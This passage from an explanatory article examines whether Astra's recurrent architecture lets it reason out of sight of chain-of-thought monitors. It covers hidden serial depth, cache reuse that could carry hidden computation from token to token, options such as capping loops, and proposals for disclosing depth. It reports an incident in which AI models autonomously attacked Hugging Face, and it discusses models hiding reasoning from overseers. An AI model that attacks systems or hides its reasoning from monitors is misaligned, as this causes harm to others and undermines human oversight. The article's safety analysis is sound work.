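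OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain the increase in control, but that statement doesn't cover the longer time horizon. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, links the growth in unwritten ability to better pretraining. Sheffield and colleagues think the cause of the decline in monitorability is unclear, and that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

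A rough calculation supports their caution. Astra's horizon is about 8.6 times Sol's. If each doubling of the horizon takes 1.3 times as many layers, as Redwood Research's extrapolation suggests, depth would have to grow about 2.3-fold to explain the whole difference. That growth is compatible with Pachocki's statement, because Sol could be shallower than GPT-4 and Astra deeper. But the extrapolation is uncertain, and repeated layers probably add less than separate ones, so the calculation shows only that the factor of two doesn't rule out depth as a major cause.

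*Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes a small outside test in which models did long chains of arithmetic without writing out the steps. Astra handled chains about four times as long as Sol could. The tester then found that Astra was partly using statistical shortcuts and designed tasks that blocked the obvious ones. On those tasks, Astra still beat every other model tested by a factor of about three.

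The same post raises the question of whether OpenAI's depth figure covers one token or a whole output. Geiping and colleagues' paper on Huginn describes saving memory by reusing storage for attention data. If a model runs ten loops but has room for only five loops' data, the sixth loop overwrites the first loop's data. The first loop at the next token can then read a result from the sixth, so hidden computation can continue from token to token. A depth figure for one token would not rule this out, though there is no public evidence that Astra works this way, and a commenter thinks OpenAI's statements would border on lies if it did.

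### Should developers avoid recurrence?

The case against recurrence starts from the fact that ordinary transformers have to write out part of their reasoning when a task needs many serial steps. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations, relies on this limitation. Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, adds that models struggle to suppress information in their reasoning even when told to, and lists a shift to latent reasoning among four threats to monitoring. Recurrence weakens the first protection, the need to write reasoning out, and Astra's greater control over its chain of thought has already weakened the second, the difficulty of suppressing information.

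Written reasoning has also helped people investigate a real incident. In July 2026, several OpenAI models autonomously attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened. He called OpenAI's reported use of recurrence "potentially reckless". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

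Several of the experts Kahn consulted worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. Some people want a norm that companies never give up monitorability for performance, and Hashim reports that they see even a small step as "crossing the Rubicon". A ban on recurrence would be simpler to state than a limit on depth, and harder to relax gradually.

But such a ban would also draw an odd line, forbidding a model that runs 60 layers twice while allowing one with 120 separate layers and the same depth. People who focus on effective depth see no reason to treat these models differently. One reader of *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* argues that looping makes deception no easier than any other improvement in efficiency does.

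The post's author agrees about models of equal depth but is more concerned about looped ones because they are easier to deepen later. Adding layers to an ordinary model makes pretraining slower and more expensive, and nobody can add more once the model is in use. A looped model can do most of its training with few loops and then, perhaps after a little fine-tuning, run with many.

This is also the main worry of Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. He wrote that if the report was accurate, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". After Pachocki's reply, he welcomed the information about depth but noted that Astra could still have a "dial" that OpenAI has set low and could easily turn up. He asked three things:

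1. Can OpenAI readily run Astra at much greater depth and get correspondingly better performance, if necessary after a tiny amount of fine-tuning?
2. Is Astra's ability to reason without writing well above the previous trend?
3. Does the architecture make it natural to scale up depth massively in a future training run?

He would be much less concerned if Astra used only a few loops and adding more didn't help much.

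The longer time horizon suggests that the answer to the second question is yes, unless Astra had seen the problems before. On the first question, results from other models are mixed. Ouro and the models from Prairie and colleagues gained little or nothing from running more loops than in training, but Thinking Machines Lab's research model kept improving. Choosing a looped model therefore doesn't guarantee that running extra loops after training will improve its results.

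On the third question, the trend in published models is reassuring because the largest ones use only two loops. That could change. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* predicts that recurrence will become more practical as companies shift compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

Geoffrey Irving, who also works on AI safety, doubts that a moderate depth limit offers much protection. The experts in circuit complexity he had asked so far agreed that a limit has to be very low to be of much use. He calls a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound" and compares it to announcing, without giving the error rates, that a company monitors chains of thought.

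Merrill and Sabharwal's proofs about graph problems support Irving's view, since they imply that limiting a model to 100 layers guarantees little. But nobody has shown that language models learn the method in those proofs, so the proofs don't show that a 100-layer model can hide complex plans.

Others would set the threshold much higher. Fabien Roger proposed that an AI still reasons primarily in text if information never passes through more than 100,000 serial operations without being written down. He estimates that one forward pass of GPT-3 takes about 400 serial operations, so his threshold would allow 250 such passes per token. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that twice GPT-4's depth is too little for a model to work out a robust way around its overseers without writing down its reasoning, but that 10 or 20 times might be enough. No experiment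 has established where the threshold is.

A different objection is that chain-of-thought monitoring is too fragile to rely on, with or without recurrence. Pachocki describes it as OpenAI's primary bet for checking how alignment generalizes, but writes that the company's ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing". He gives three reasons, none of them architectural:

- Models' reasoning increasingly blends with communication and tool use, which developers have to supervise, so training pressure can reach the reasoning too.
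- Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
- Better pretraining lets them do more without writing.

He hopes to strengthen chain-of-thought monitoring and combine it with monitors with direct access to a network's internal states. A commenter on *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* is more pessimistic and expects models that keep learning after deployment to store what they learn in forms people can't read.

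Avoiding loops does less to protect monitoring if monitoring is going to fail anyway. But if better pretraining already lets models do more without writing out their reasoning, extra depth would probably speed up the decline of monitoring and leave developers less time to build alternatives. The fragility of monitoring is therefore a good reason to invest in other methods, but it doesn't justify adding depth.

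### What each option costs and protects

Suppose a developer starts with a 60-layer model. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the table shows the longest path that information could take through the layers without passing through a written token.

| Design | Layers to store | Longest unwritten path |
|---|---|---|
| 60 layers, run once | 60 | 60 layers |
| 60 layers, run twice | 60 | 120 layers |
| 120 separate layers, run once | 120 | 120 layers |
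| 60 layers, run ten times | 60 | 600 layers |
| 60 layers, run twice, where the first loop can read the second loop's data from the previous token | 60 | about 60,000 layers |

The simplest option is a cap on loops. Most language-model developers would lose little from a limit of two or three at the moment, because later loops add less and less. But the design in the last row and the *Recurrent Looped Transformer* would both comply, even though their hidden paths grow with the text. To be effective, a cap has to apply to the longest hidden path over a whole output.

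Such a cap could sacrifice a lot of efficiency if much deeper models turn out to be better. Vegesna and Dahal (2026), in *Computational depth is all you need*, note that frontier models still have around 100 layers, about as many as GPT-3 had six years earlier. They found that greater depth made training 1.6 times as compute-efficient at 10²⁰ operations, and they project a factor of 3.1 at 10²⁶. The projection is speculative because it extends to a million times the compute of the measurement, but an advantage of that size would give developers a strong incentive to abandon a voluntary cap.

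Using separate weights at equal depth leaves the amount of hidden computation unchanged, but mostly removes the ability to adjust it by changing the number of passes. It also takes more memory, since the model in the example needs 120 layers instead of 60. In return, the model will probably predict text better for the same compute. It may also keep the reasoning benefits of looping, since Kapl and colleagues found that growing a model can provide them too. Some ability to adjust computation remains, because an extra pass or two through a grown model's middle layers also helped on one task. A developer with enough memory therefore has a reasonable alternative to looping, although separate layers may be harder for researchers to analyze than one shared block.

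Another option is to let the model loop but require readable text between bursts of computation. An ordinary looped language model already does this, as long as no hidden state bypasses the text. The text must also contain enough of the reasoning. The system card suggests that longer chains of thought would recover much of what monitors lost with Astra, but would use more tokens and slow down answers. Vegesna and Dahal consider written reasoning an inefficient substitute for depth, so this option sacrifices some performance for oversight.

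Developers could also penalize computation during training, as Graves did with the ponder cost. This saves compute and leaves less room for reasoning the task doesn't require. But a penalty lowers only the average number of loops, so a model can still use its full depth on rare inputs. If developers penalize written tokens but not loops, training will favor models that move reasoning out of the text. Penalizing loops more heavily than text should encourage models to keep reasoning in the text, though nobody has tested this in a large language model.

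Whichever design a developer chooses, safety tests should cover every loop setting that someone could deploy. Testing only the lowest and highest settings isn't enough, because performance can rise and then fall as loops increase. With ten loop settings and four levels of reasoning effort, a company would have 40 combinations to test. It could reduce that number by offering fewer settings. With an open-weight model, testing can't stop anyone from choosing a higher loop count, so testers also need to go beyond the range used in training. To answer Greenblatt's first question, they would also have to fine-tune the model for more loops.

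### Disclosing depth

Since developers can calculate opaque serial depth before training, they could also disclose it then. For models with a variable number of loops, Sheffield and colleagues consider the greatest depth used in practice the most important figure to report. They also suggest reporting the greatest depth at which the model could readily run and perform well, which would show whether its depth could be increased beyond what is used in practice.

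In *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), Redwood Research asks AI companies to do three things. The first is to publish regular, independently verified reports on the depth of their near-frontier models. These include all general-purpose models, even internal prototypes, that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. To avoid confusion from different ways of counting, a company could give depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth, calculated in the same way.

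The verifiers might not need to see the architecture. Redwood thinks interviews with employees, and a way for staff to report false statements to the verifier, could be enough. A company could also, or instead, report whether a new method improves performance without written reasoning by more than its effect on overall performance would predict. This would help with cases like Astra, where depth alone doesn't explain how much the model can do.

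The second request is for evidence about monitorability. Companies would test whether their models can reason without showing it in their chains of thought, and give outside experts the unredacted results. The experts would run their own experiments and publish their findings, leaving out trade secrets where necessary. Redwood suggests a review about every six months, and possibly another whenever a new method produces a near-frontier model with much greater depth.

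Finally, each company would publish a policy on which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would show that one of them doesn't reduce monitorability, and how it weighs monitorability against performance. It would also disclose roughly how much research effort it puts into them.

The proposal would have settled much of the argument about Astra, including whether OpenAI's figure covers one token or a whole output. Companies would have to give up some secrecy, which Redwood acknowledges but considers worthwhile. Sheffield and colleagues note that their depth measure would not detect whether deeply recurrent models had switched from communicating with each other in text to communicating in hidden states, so Redwood also asks companies to disclose how their agents communicate. Disclosure alone doesn't limit depth. OpenAI states in the system card that it "will not accept further degradation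 of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that alignment generalizes, but the card doesn't specify the limit.

So far, these are only requests. The 2025 joint paper, which Pachocki co-wrote, had already asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability. In the EU, this request has some regulatory backing. According to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026), the EU's code of practice has developers file these reports with the AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI models. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

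Outside researchers may never see a filing to a regulator, so it isn't equivalent to the public reports that Redwood wants. Pachocki wants to go further than voluntary commitments and calls for "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue that advances in AI capabilities must not reduce people's ability to scrutinize the systems. To apply that principle to architecture, regulators would need a measure they can check before training, such as depth, and a limit on it. Experts still disagree widely on that limit, as Irving's and Roger's proposals show.
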